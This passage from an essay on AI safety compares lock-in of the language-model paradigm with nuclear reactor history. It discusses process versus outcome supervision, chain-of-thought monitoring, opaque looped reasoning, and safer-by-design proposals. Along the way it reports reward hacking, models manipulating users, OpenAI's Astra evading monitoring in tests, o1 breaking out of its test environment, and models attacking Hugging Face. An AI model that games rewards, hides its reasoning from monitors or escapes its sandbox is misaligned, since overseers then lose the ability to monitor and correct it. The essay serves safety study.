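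A rival method that reached the same ability with much less computing power could fall below such a threshold. Caputo sees this as a weakness in the law, since the new method might be just as dangerous. But it also means these thresholds do little to protect scaling from competition and, if anything, give developers a small reason to look for alternatives.

### The turn to reasoning models

In early 2025, Caputo reported that several leading companies had been disappointed by their latest large pretraining runs, though he noted that others disputed this. One possible cause was a shortage of good text. By one estimate, the world's stock was about 300 trillion tokens, and leading models were already using around 15 trillion.

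Developers responded by putting more effort into reasoning models, which produce a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. They train these models partly on tasks with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. The models also use more computing power for each answer. The laboratories were willing to change their methods when returns from the old one seemed to be falling, and progress continued.

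The shift to reasoning models is only weak evidence against lock-in. The companies building them kept the transformer, the chips and the pretraining stage, and added a new stage on top, so reasoning models are what the IAEA would call an evolutionary design. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, says that most of what such models know still comes from pretraining. The shift shows that the established design can absorb new ideas, which makes it harder for a rival to displace.

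Shah and colleagues note that current architectures give up some capacity for sequential reasoning so that developers can train them in parallel, which suits the hardware. Reasoning models also partly make up for this loss by writing out their steps and reading each one before producing the next.

### Would laboratories switch if scaling stalled?

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks they would, and quickly. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* he is answering people who say that advanced AI must be far away because it needs a new paradigm. He first estimates how soon one might arrive, using a rule of thumb called Lindy's law. If something has gone on for T years, the chance that it will go on for at least t more is roughly

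T / (T + t)

The transformer appeared about nine years ago. Based only on that elapsed time, the chance of waiting at least another nine years for an equally important advance is 9/(9 + 9), or 50 per cent. The chance of waiting at least three more years is 9/(9 + 3), or 75 per cent, which leaves a 25 per cent chance that the advance comes sooner. These figures are very rough because they use no other information about AI research.

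He says AI laboratories won't risk a new paradigm while extra computing power still improves language models. If that stops, he expects a few months of confusion while they try the proposals they already have. Then they would scale up whichever one worked, using the computing power they had already built up.

Alexander agrees with Shah and colleagues that success with the current approach keeps laboratories from investing in others, but they disagree about how useful existing equipment would be to a new approach. This probably depends on the method. A new design that still consists mostly of matrix multiplication could use existing data centres almost immediately, while something like a spiking network might need new chips, which take years to develop.

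Alexander also assumes that somebody has kept the alternatives in working order, which did not happen with breeder reactors. When Congress stopped the sodium breeder in 1983, the molten salt programme had been closed for seven years, and nobody trusted its cost estimates enough to revive it. Testing an idea in AI is much cheaper than building a reactor, but a method that has only worked on small problems could still take more than a few months to develop.

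### Yann LeCun and the new start-ups

Some investors are funding alternatives even though scaling has not stalled. Yann LeCun, the best-known critic of language models, was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025. Before he left, he said that scaling language models would not by itself produce human-level AI. His new company, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion, even though it had no plans to generate revenue.

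LeCun's design is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. A language model predicts the next token, and some image models predict individual pixels. A JEPA system first compresses its input into an abstract summary that leaves out unnecessary detail, then makes its predictions at that level. For example, to predict that a cup pushed off a table will break, it would not need to predict the pattern of light on every piece.

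LeCun wants to combine this with a second system that takes actions and learns from their consequences. The first would act as a world model, an internal model of how one event leads to another, which the second could use to try out actions before taking them. There is some evidence that this works on a small scale. A robot using Meta's V-JEPA 2 followed commands to move objects it had not seen before. But for now such planning is limited to fairly short, specific tasks.

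Two other start-ups have raised about as much as AMI Labs, and a third has raised far less, according to Transformer:

| Company | Approach | Money raised in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | World models that predict the results of actions | Over $1 billion |
| World Labs | World models that generate three-dimensional scenes | $1 billion |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Reinforcement learning without human data | Over $1 billion |
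| Unreasonable Labs | Language models combined with symbolic rules | $13.5 million |

The established laboratories are also looking for new approaches. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said there is roughly a 50 per cent chance that human-level AI still needs one or two big ideas. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new architectures.

A company developing an alternative to large language models can raise a billion dollars before it has a product, which no molten salt company could have done in the 1970s. Still, the alternatives are far behind language models. The head of Odyssey, a world model company, compares today's world models to GPT-2, an early language model with less than a hundredth as many parameters as its successor, GPT-3. World models also need first-person video of ordinary tasks, which is much scarcer than text, so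 companies are paying people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry.

The alternatives to language models are not necessarily safer. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, argues that language models pick up something close to ordinary human values from the text they learn from. A system that learns only from its own experience doesn't have this starting point. In an early OpenAI experiment, a program learning to play a boat-racing game drove in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Marblestone thinks developers may have "dodged a bullet" by commercialising language models first. If he is right, concentrating on language models has so far favoured the safer approach, though his argument rests on plausibility and not on a comparison of finished systems.

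### Results or lock-in?

So far scaling seems to be winning mainly on results. Its returns do increase with use, and more clearly than those of light water reactors, whose costs rose as utilities built more of them. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, four years of progress means six halvings, and the same result takes only

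(1/2)⁶ = 1/64

of the computing power. A rival would have to catch up with a method that is improving this fast. But this doesn't prove lock-in, because nobody has shown a rival that would reward laboratories for switching even if switching cost nothing.

One way to find out would be to test rivals at several sizes and look at how fast they improve. Suppose the incumbent makes errors on 10 per cent of tasks at a small budget, and each tenfold increase in computing power cuts its error rate by 30 per cent. A rival starts at 20 per cent but cuts its error rate by half each time:

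| Relative computing budget | Incumbent's error rate | Rival's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% |
| 10 | 7% | 10% |
| 100 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 3.4% | 2.5% |

A laboratory that ran only the smallest test would reject the rival, as Cowan's planner rejected the better reactor after one bad result. Good evidence of lock-in would be several rivals that had better scaling curves than language models and still could not get money for larger tests. The lead of scaling would be justified if the rivals' curves were worse even on chips that suited them. The new start-ups have enough money to run some of these tests.

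If scaling stalled, how laboratories responded would help show whether they had been locked in to it. Alexander expects them to move to a better method within months, which would suggest that their earlier concentration on scaling was a sensible response to good results. Lock-in would be the more likely explanation if they kept adding computing power for years while a tested alternative did better.

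Neither test would be enough for a rival whose main advantage was safety. In Alexander's account, laboratories switch when their models stop getting more capable, and a safer model with the same abilities would not give them that reason to switch. They might stay with language models because of lock-in, or because much of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on other people.

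## Rewarding steps or results in language models

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. Process supervision rewards a model for each sound step of that working, while outcome supervision rewards it only for the final answer. In 2022 and 2023, several groups of researchers recommended process supervision, partly because they thought it was safer. The reasoning models that followed were trained mainly with outcome supervision. This looks like another safer method losing to a more convenient one, though it is less clear than in the reactor case that process supervision was safer or that it has lost.

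### A right answer from a wrong method

Suppose a baker fills two trays with two loaves each, then sells one loaf. How many are left? A model might make these three attempts:

| First step | Second step | Reward for the outcome | Rewards for the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 = 4 | 4 − 1 = 3 | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| 2 + 2 = 4 | 4 − 1 = 3 | 1 | 0 and 0 |
| 2 × 2 = 4 | 4 − 1 = 2 | 0 | 1 and 0 |

Here a step earns a reward only if it and every step before it are sound. The second attempt adds the number of trays to the number of loaves per tray, which gives the right answer only because 2 + 2 equals 2 × 2. With three trays of five loaves, the same method gives 3 + 5 − 1 = 7 instead of 14. Outcome supervision rewards the second attempt as much as the first, and gives the third no credit for its correct first step.

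Training on answers would probably still remove this mistake, because adding trays to loaves gives the wrong answer to most problems. But it would not remove a bad method that keeps producing well-rewarded results.

### The safety argument

Ought, a group that was working on AI for scientific literature reviews, discussed bad methods of that kind in its essay *The spectrum* (2022). Any measure of results is a stand-in for what people want, and it can't fully separate what is good from what only seems good. Ought expected that sufficiently capable systems would eventually raise their scores by compromising sensors or corrupting institutions, if that was easier than doing the job.

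Ought's alternative was to break a long task into short steps that people can understand, and to judge each step by whether it is a sensible way to do its part of the task. Similarly, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, and they didn't need to see similar telescopes succeed first. The approach would also help with tasks such as forecasting decades ahead, where nobody can wait for the outcome before giving a reward.

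*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of the danger of rewarding results. An assistant trained to maximise a user's total satisfaction might learn to push the user towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. If people instead reward each action on its own merits, a later change in the user's tastes does not increase the reward for the action that caused it.

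Ought called its approach "safety by construction", but it would not qualify as inherently safe by the IAEA's strict standard, because a person or program grading the steps can miss a bad one. Grading steps also requires more understanding than grading results. Uesato and colleagues point out that a developer can train a system to design computer chips by measuring the area and power consumption of its designs, but would need expert knowledge of chip layout to judge each decision.

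### Two experiments on mathematics

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the methods on primary-school word problems, using a 70-billion-parameter model. One version learned to imitate complete solutions written by people, which is a form of process supervision. Another learned from its own attempts that reached the right answer. Each version produced 96 solutions to a problem, and the researchers selected one by majority vote or with a grader, a second model that scores solutions. People then checked the working in 200 correctly answered problems for each setup.

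| Training | Grader | Wrong answers | Faulty working among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | None | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | None | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcomes | Trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Outcome supervision got nearly as many answers right and needed much less human work, at most four tokens per question instead of hundreds. But more of its right answers came with faulty working. In a problem about face masks, the model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the correct total. The figures for faulty working are noisy, though. The 19.8 per cent would be 7.9 per cent if a mistake counted only when both raters saw it, and 31.7 per cent if it counted when either did.

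Another result favoured outcome supervision. The grader trained only on final answers agreed with people's labels for the steps 85 per cent of the time, but with the labels for the answers only 77 per cent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a grader can recognise a sound step more easily than it can work out the answer. When they trained the outcome-based model using this grader's scores, faulty working fell to 5.5 per cent without any human labels on its steps. They warned that this might not hold outside mathematics, because in mathematics a bad step rarely leads to a right answer. In other settings, a model could, for example, get better ratings from users by manipulating them.

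OpenAI ran a larger experiment on MATH, a harder set of problems, and collected 800,000 human labels on individual steps. The researchers generated many solutions to each problem and had two grader models, one trained on steps and one on final answers, each pick the best. The grader trained on steps picked a correct solution for 78 per cent of a sample of the test problems. It beat the other grader at every number of solutions tested, and its lead grew as that number increased.

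OpenAI claimed a "negative alignment tax, at least in the math domain" in its announcement *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), meaning that the safer method also performed better. OpenAI hoped this would encourage others to adopt the method, but said it did not know how far the result would extend beyond mathematics.

This comparison tested how well graders choose between finished solutions. Using a grader to train a model is more demanding, because the model changes in response to the scores. If the grader wrongly rewards some kind of step, the model will learn to produce more steps of that kind.

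### Why outcome rewards spread

Step labels are expensive. If each of OpenAI's 800,000 labels took half a minute, the work would have taken

800,000 × 30 / 3,600 ≈ 6,700 hours.

A program can check a numerical answer almost instantly. According to *MM-PRM* (2025), human labelling is particularly hard to scale in fields such as mathematics, where labellers need expert knowledge.

Researchers therefore automated the labels. They stop a solution after a given step, have a model finish it several times, and count how many of the final answers are right. If seven of eight are right, the step scores 0.875. This is much cheaper, but a wrong step can score high if it leads to the right answer. In the baker problem, the wrong step 2 + 2 = 4 gives the right number of loaves, so most of the final answers will probably be right and the step will get a high score. Training on these labels rewards steps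 for leading to good results, which gives up much of the safety benefit.

The Chinese company DeepSeek showed how well a model could do without step rewards. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it describes a first version, R1-Zero, that reasoned strongly but was hard to read and mixed languages. As the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains, R1-Zero's training used simple rules that checked whether the answer was right and the format correct. DeepSeek deliberately avoided learned graders at this stage to prevent reward hacking, in which training finds ways to earn a high reward without doing the task properly. (It did use learned graders later, to make the finished R1 model more helpful and harmless.)

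DeepSeek had tried process rewards early in the project and listed them among its unsuccessful attempts. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. It also found that using a model to grade steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and that the grader needs retraining. The finished R1 performed about as well as a version of OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tasks, which gave other developers good evidence that the cheaper method worked.

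### Step rewards since 2025

Researchers are still extending process supervision to new kinds of work. *PRO-Step* (2026) applies it to answers that depend on retrieved documents, and *BioPRM* (2026) applies it to written laboratory procedures in biology.

*VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly on a step-grader's scores can still exploit its flaws, which makes it risky to use those scores as the main reward. For agents, which take actions as well as writing text, it is still often unclear whether a single action was correct. Researchers then have to estimate the action's value from the eventual outcome, according to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026). That paper proposes replacing the learned grader with programmed checks on each step. These checks are harder to exploit, but they cover only what a programmer can specify.

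These papers show that research continues, but they don't show what the leading laboratories use in their largest training runs. Ought's broader idea has also survived, and according to an update to *Thoughts on process-based supervision*, people now also call it MONA, short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". The model is trained to maximize only the reward for its current action, while the overseer considers the long-term consequences.

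### Reasoning that people can read

Language models have a different safety advantage, which nobody planned. A transformer processes each token through a fixed number of layers, probably around 100 in leading models, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*. A result from the top layer can return to the bottom only as written text. If each layer does one step, a calculation that needs 250 steps in sequence takes three passes through the layers, and the model writes down an intermediate result after each of the first two. Developers let models write out their reasoning to make them more capable, but the written reasoning also lets people read how a model reached its answer.

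Light water reactors involved similar luck. The navy wanted a compact engine, and the design it got also had a safety benefit, because its chain reaction slows down if the water boils away.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls readable reasoning a "new and fragile" opportunity for AI safety. Its contributors include researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. The paper argues that a model has to use text as its working memory on sufficiently hard tasks, and that people can usually understand this text because the model learned from human language. An automated monitor can read the reasoning and flag signs of misbehaviour, such as the phrase "Let's hack", which models have sometimes written when preparing to exploit a flaw in their training.

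A monitor like this is added safety, because it only works if it detects the problem. Korbak and colleagues accept that written reasoning can leave things out, that some harmful actions need little reasoning, and that future models may learn to hide what they are doing.

Korbak and colleagues warn that process supervision, which rewards the reasoning itself, may produce more acceptable text that gives a less accurate picture of how the model reached its decision. Pure outcome supervision does not push the model to make its reasoning look harmless, because the reasoning only has to help it reach a good answer. But outcome supervision may not keep the reasoning readable, because with enough training the text can drift away from ordinary English. Korbak and colleagues also think some forms of process supervision might improve safety enough to justify a small loss of monitorability. It is therefore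 uncertain which method is safer overall.

Keeping reasoning readable can also reduce a model's performance. DeepSeek rewarded R1 for keeping to one language, which made its reasoning easier to read but its results slightly worse.

### Reasoning without words

A model can also do more of its reasoning internally. In a looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, a block of layers feeds its output back into itself, several times if necessary, before the model writes anything. This output, sometimes called "neuralese", is a list of thousands of numbers that nobody can yet read reliably.

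In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) built a latent reasoning model with 3.5 billion parameters. They say the design needs no special training data, can work with a small amount of text at a time, and can capture reasoning that is hard to put into words.

The main commercial attraction is efficiency. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, reports studies in which looped transformers matched standard ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power. If that held for leading models, a company that refused to use looping would need between

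1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2 and 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10

times as much computing power for the same performance. Even the lower figure would be a much larger safety cost than the 17.5 per cent of output that X-energy's pebble-bed reactor might have to give up. Hidden reasoning is also harder for competitors to copy.

Not every looped model is opaque. Sebastian Raschka points out that looping just reuses layers. His example, Nanbeige4.2-3B, runs through the same 22 layers twice, making it equivalent to a 44-layer model, and a leading model probably has more layers than that. But a 100-layer model that looped ten times could do up to 1,000 steps between written tokens, so the 250-step calculation might leave no written trace. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way to measure how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down, and the group wants AI companies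 to disclose such information.

### OpenAI's Astra

At the start of September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used looping in part of GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said this might be the worst development for AI safety so far, if true. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the paper by Korbak and colleagues, replied that the company cared deeply about monitoring written reasoning. He and his colleagues said they had limited the looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* also concludes that the amount of hidden reasoning is probably bounded.

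Several experts told Kahn they were less worried about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning.

When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, it stated in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. It also evaded monitoring in some tests that pushed it to do so. OpenAI said that these findings came largely from such tests, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall.

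Astra shows that a company can release a model that is harder to monitor while making monitorability a core research goal. It doesn't show that looping made a model less safe, because the statement does not attribute the decline to looping, and Pachocki expects monitoring could become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture.

### Which causes from the reactor history apply

Outcome supervision had some of the advantages that helped light water reactors. In 2022, Ought believed that DeepMind and OpenAI had better infrastructure for training on outcomes than for collecting feedback on steps, and that their researchers preferred outcome-based methods even where these worked worse. Mathematics and coding were early uses that suited outcome supervision, as submarines were for light water reactors.

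DeepSeek's early failure with process rewards resembles the bad first trial in Cowan's model. But unlike the molten salt reactor, process rewards did not depend on one funder, and other researchers kept testing them. No safety rule requires outcome rewards. A laboratory could use process rewards in its next training run with the same chips and much of the same software, so switching costs little compared with changing reactor types.

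The simplest explanation is that outcome supervision was cheaper and worked better where programs could check the answers. OpenAI based its claim that process supervision was both safer and more effective on experiments in choosing between solutions to mathematics problems. DeepSeek ran into the method's difficulties when it tried to train a general reasoning model, much as Rickover said that people who build reactors discover problems that don't appear in paper designs. It is less clear which method will win for work that nobody can judge reliably by its results, which is where Uesato and colleagues think process supervision is most appropriate.

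Readable reasoning is an established design that is also the safer one, and the threat to it has a different cause. Developers and their customers would get the savings from hidden reasoning, while some of the harm from a model that nobody could monitor would fall on other people. Developers have their own reasons to keep reasoning readable. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading the models' reasoning was one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened. But a company that keeps its models' reasoning readable may have to compete with cheaper models whose reasoning is hidden. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned that commercial pressure could help end this kind of monitoring. That could happen without any lock-in, because a developer that made an unreadable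 model much more cheaply would give its competitors a reason to do the same.

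## AI designs proposed as safer from the start

Nobody planned for language models' reasoning to be readable, and competition may take this advantage away. Some researchers want to build AI whose safety doesn't depend on such luck. If one of their designs would work, AI has a safer approach that could lose out, as the second half of the fifth premise requires. Four questions apply to each design: what would make it safe, at what scale has anyone shown this, how much would it reduce performance or raise costs, and who is funding it now?

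### Tools and services instead of agents

An AI tool gives a person an answer, such as a translation or a diagnosis, and the person decides what to do with it, while an agent acts on its own. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that very advanced AI could consist of many narrow services instead of one general agent. If a customer asked for a contract to be translated, a system trained for that job would do it within a fixed budget of time and computing power, then stop. If no suitable service existed, services that specialise in AI development would build one. Progress could still be fast, but no system would need long-term goals of its own, and people would decide which services to build and how to combine them.

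Narrow AI already works at full scale. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, predicts the shapes of proteins extremely well and cannot do anything else. But nobody has shown that a collection of such systems can replace a general agent.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen predicted that agents would outcompete tools that only advise people, because agents would be more intelligent, efficient and valuable. Choosing what to look up, calculate and practise is itself a series of actions, so a system that learns to choose well will also give better answers. Waiting for human approval also slows the work. If a programming job takes 1,000 actions of five seconds each, an agent finishes in about 83 minutes. If a person spends a minute approving each action, the job takes about 1,083 minutes, or 13 times as long.

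Checking takes much less time if people review only some of the actions. Approving only the riskiest 1 per cent would add ten minutes, but this requires a reliable way to identify those actions.

Gwern's forecast has held up better than Drexler's alternative. AI companies are building agents because users want them and building them makes business sense, according to *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website for a book warning about advanced AI. In *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann illustrates what agents can now do with the example of Claude Opus 4.6, a language model that rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself. Human engineers would have needed an estimated 2 to 17 weeks.

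Drexler was partly right that AI systems would do limited tasks, since a coding agent usually starts on request and stops when the job is done. But giving an AI a limited task doesn't guarantee that it will use limited methods. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes how OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests.

Companies still pay for narrow AI wherever it is good enough. For general work, tools seem to be losing to agents because agents do more for buyers, while part of the harm from a badly behaved agent falls on other people. Tools can lose for these reasons even if the market isn't locked in to agents.

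### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes a way to use a powerful AI without having to trust it. A mathematical world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then checks a proof that the AI will stay within the specification if the world model is accurate.

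Suppose an AI controls the outlet valve of a water tank. According to the world model, at most 1 metre of water flows in each hour, and a fully open valve drains 2 metres. The specification is that the level must never pass 10 metres. Each hour the AI proposes a valve setting, and a separate program, the gatekeeper, works out whether the level could pass 10 metres with the largest possible inflow. If it couldn't, the gatekeeper accepts the setting. Otherwise a backup controller opens the valve fully, and the level falls by at least

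2 − 1 = 1 metre an hour.

If the level starts at or below 10 metres, it can therefore never rise above 10, even if the AI is incompetent or hostile. The AI can also help find proofs for more complicated systems, because a small, trusted program can check them, and checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one.

But the proof holds only if the world model is accurate. If a flood brings in 3 metres of water an hour and the backup can drain only 2, a full tank overflows despite the proof. Engineers can measure a river and leave a margin for floods, but nobody has a comparable model of how millions of people will react to an AI's advice, or a mathematical definition of every outcome they would consider harmful.

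Ammann accepts that as AI takes over more of the proving, safety will depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions that people have to audit. She proposes monitors that compare incoming observations with the world model and raise an alarm when the two don't match. Specifications could also limit the probability of harm relative to doing nothing, which is easier to meet than a guarantee of no harm. These measures are sensible, but a monitor is a safeguard added to a design, not a safer design in itself, and its alarm may come too late to prevent harm.

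The best demonstration so far involves ordinary software. An American military research programme, HACMS, put formally verified components on real systems, including a manned helicopter, and they withstood sustained attacks by testers. But in the past, the effort of proving software correct has grown steeply with its size. That effort is the main burden of making systems safe this way, and Ammann hopes AI will reduce it.

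Ammann directs Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. Its original aims, from 2024, were to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees and to build agreement that developers should release powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled a competition for teams to develop specialised AI for the programme, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would probably have selected no team, because he expected ordinary frontier models to gain many of the same abilities soon. ARIA moved the £18 million for this work into mathematical tools and dropped a planned second round of projects in areas such as energy and supply chains.

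By May 2026, Ammann thought it less likely that countries would agree on gatekeepers in time. The programme, which ends in late 2027, now focuses on tools that let AI agents produce verified software. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, eight cybersecurity projects are sharing £22 million.

Rapid progress in language models changed ARIA's programme, which was meant to offer a different way of using AI. ARIA is now building tools for language models, and Dalrymple hopes AI companies will train their models with them, since a proof checker is harder to fool than a set of software tests. This could make language models safer, much as passive cooling improved light water reactors, but it is less likely to produce a separate approach that could replace language models.

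### Scientist AI: a predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, thinks the trouble with language models starts with their training. Pretraining teaches them to imitate people, who have drives such as self-preservation, and reinforcement learning then rewards them for getting results. He and 12 colleagues proposed an alternative, Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). The detailed safety argument comes from Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The system would work in four steps:

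1. A program labels the training data. Measurements, calculations and proofs go in as facts. Almost everything else goes in as a claim that somebody made, with its source and date.
2. The predictor learns to estimate how likely statements are to be true. It treats the truth of a claim as one possible explanation of why somebody made it.
3. For a hard question, a second component, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements, as in a sketch of a proof. The predictor estimates the probability of each one and uses these estimates in its answer.
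4. Before the answer goes out, a guardrail estimates whether releasing it would raise the risk of harm too much.

For example, suppose one cold remedy in ten works. Ninety per cent of sellers with a working remedy say that it works, and so do 60 per cent of sellers with a useless one. A language model that learns to continue advertisements will write that the remedy works. The predictor should instead calculate the probability that an advertised remedy works:

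(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.09 / 0.63 ≈ 14 per cent

The guardrail compares log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of harm. If that probability is 1 in 1,000 when the system withholds an answer and 1 in 100 when the system releases it, releasing the answer raises the log-odds from about −6.9 to −4.6, an increase of 2.3. With a threshold of 1, the system would withhold the answer.

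The most important training rule is that developers must never reward the predictor for what happens after it gives an answer. If they rewarded a stock market forecaster whenever its published forecasts came true, it could learn to publish forecasts that move the market. A forecaster trained only on a fixed set of past records gets no reward for influencing the future. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariance and apply it even to choosing between saved versions of the predictor. Developers can use records of what happened later only as data for a new training run.

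### How strong is the safety argument?

Training could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues limit the probability of this with a formula:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

To find R, they group possible predictors by how well they score in training, before training has favoured any of them. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the most by which training can multiply that share. The argument covers harms that require many coordinated mistakes. If a predictor had to underestimate the danger in 40 separate answers, and did so by chance half the time, R would be

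(1/2)⁴⁰ ≈ 1 in 1.1 trillion.

Even if training made such predictors 1,000 times more common, the chance of getting one would be about one in a billion.

These numbers are only an illustration. Bengio and colleagues argue that R and C are small but have not measured them for a real system. The calculation also treats the 40 estimates as independent, the same weakness as in the reactor estimates that treated cooling systems as independent. A neural network uses the same parameters for every answer, so one thing it has learned could lower all 40 estimates at once, and the true share of dangerous predictors could be far higher.

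Bengio and colleagues reply that training would give no direct reward for such a pattern. The pattern would also have to show up in the Explainer's reasoning or cause errors large enough to worsen the predictor's training score. This helps if the network's reasons can be put into words, but they concede that the network might hold beliefs that cannot be put into words, so the problem of finding out what an AI really believes remains partly unsolved.

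In the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one commenter objected that a powerful predictor would form hypotheses about itself, and that something equivalent to goals could emerge even if it had no hidden aim and its predictions were accurate. A defender of the approach replied that training is still more likely to produce a dangerous agent the more it rewards outcomes.

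Accuracy alone can't always determine which forecast to announce, because announcing a forecast can help make it come true. Suppose that announcing a 1 per cent chance of a bank failing keeps depositors calm, while announcing 95 per cent starts a run that usually ruins it. Either forecast would be accurate. Bengio and colleagues would leave the choice to separate code with explicit rules that people can inspect, but somebody would still have to write good rules.

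The argument also does not cover misuse, honest mistakes, or agents that people build around the predictor. Developers have to define the harm that the guardrail is meant to detect. Bengio and colleagues say their definition need not be perfect, and that a definition that could withstand determined optimisation would arguably solve the whole alignment problem. They also have not yet written a complete procedure for labelling the data.

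### LawZero's results and money

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build Scientist AI. The project has produced more theory than results so far. In one experiment listed on LawZero's *Research* page, researchers disturbed the internal activity of ordinary language models (8 to 32 billion parameters) on one sentence, and the models could easily tell which sentence it was. This helps researchers study whether models can detect that they are in training, but it doesn't test Scientist AI. LawZero plans to show its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026), an article that strongly favours the project.

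Bengio told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the method only requires changing the training objective and how developers process the data. If so, developers could keep much of their equipment, and switching would be far easier than changing reactor types. According to the host, Rob Wiblin, Bengio thinks the system need not cost more and might be more capable. Nobody will know whether the safer design is more expensive or less capable until somebody trains a predictor and a language model with the same computing power.

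Customers also want agents. Bengio now believes he can turn the predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees, but the 2026 safety argument doesn't cover such an agent. In the meantime, LawZero wants to use the predictor to block harmful actions by other companies' agents. The predictor might be safe by design, but in that role it would be a safeguard added to other systems, and it would protect people only when it recognised the harm in time.

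Money is less of a problem than it was. LawZero started in June 2025 with 15 staff and US$30 million, enough for about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). In September 2026 Canada and Germany promised it up to C$300 million, part of which will pay for more researchers and its own computing centre (LawZero, 2026). Even the full amount is less than a quarter of what LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised. Wiblin also reports critics' simpler objection that leading AI systems are advancing so fast, and cost so much to match, that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter.

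### Raising a model, and the lesson of Chernobyl

Some researchers would keep the language model but change its training data. In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) object that developers build a model's abilities first and add values later, so a clever prompt or further training can get around those values. They want to include values from the first token. For example, they would train the model on a first-person account of someone reading *Moby Dick* instead of the bare text. The same narrator would appear throughout the training data, learning from teachers and relatives, with simple lessons before difficult ones. They hope this would make the model's knowledge and values hard to separate.

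An existing model would rewrite the training text. If this cost $1 per million tokens, rewriting 15 trillion tokens would cost

15,000,000 × $1 = $15 million,

which a leading laboratory could easily afford. A larger cost might be flexibility, since customers want models they can adapt to many purposes. Aydin and colleagues report no experiment of their own and accept that the method may not be enough by itself. The teacher's faults could also pass to the student, and deeply learned values would be harder to correct if they turned out to be wrong.

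Aydin and colleagues support their case with the history of nuclear reactors. They say engineers used added devices to control the inherent weaknesses of early designs, until disasters such as Chernobyl in 1986 prompted massive research on reactors that are safe by design.

Research on passively safe reactors began before Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, though the accident may have increased interest in them. In 1958, the company General Atomic started up TRIGA, a small research reactor whose fuel limits a surge in power as it heats up. American utilities asked for passive safety in the early 1980s, after Three Mile Island. Argonne carried out its two tests on the EBR-II reactor 23 days before the Chernobyl explosion.

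The correct history gives Aydin and colleagues a better reason not to wait for an AI disaster, which is that an accident doesn't guarantee anybody will pay to develop a safer alternative. Safer reactor designs existed before Chernobyl, and eight years after the accident Congress ended the programme that had tested one of them, EBR-II.

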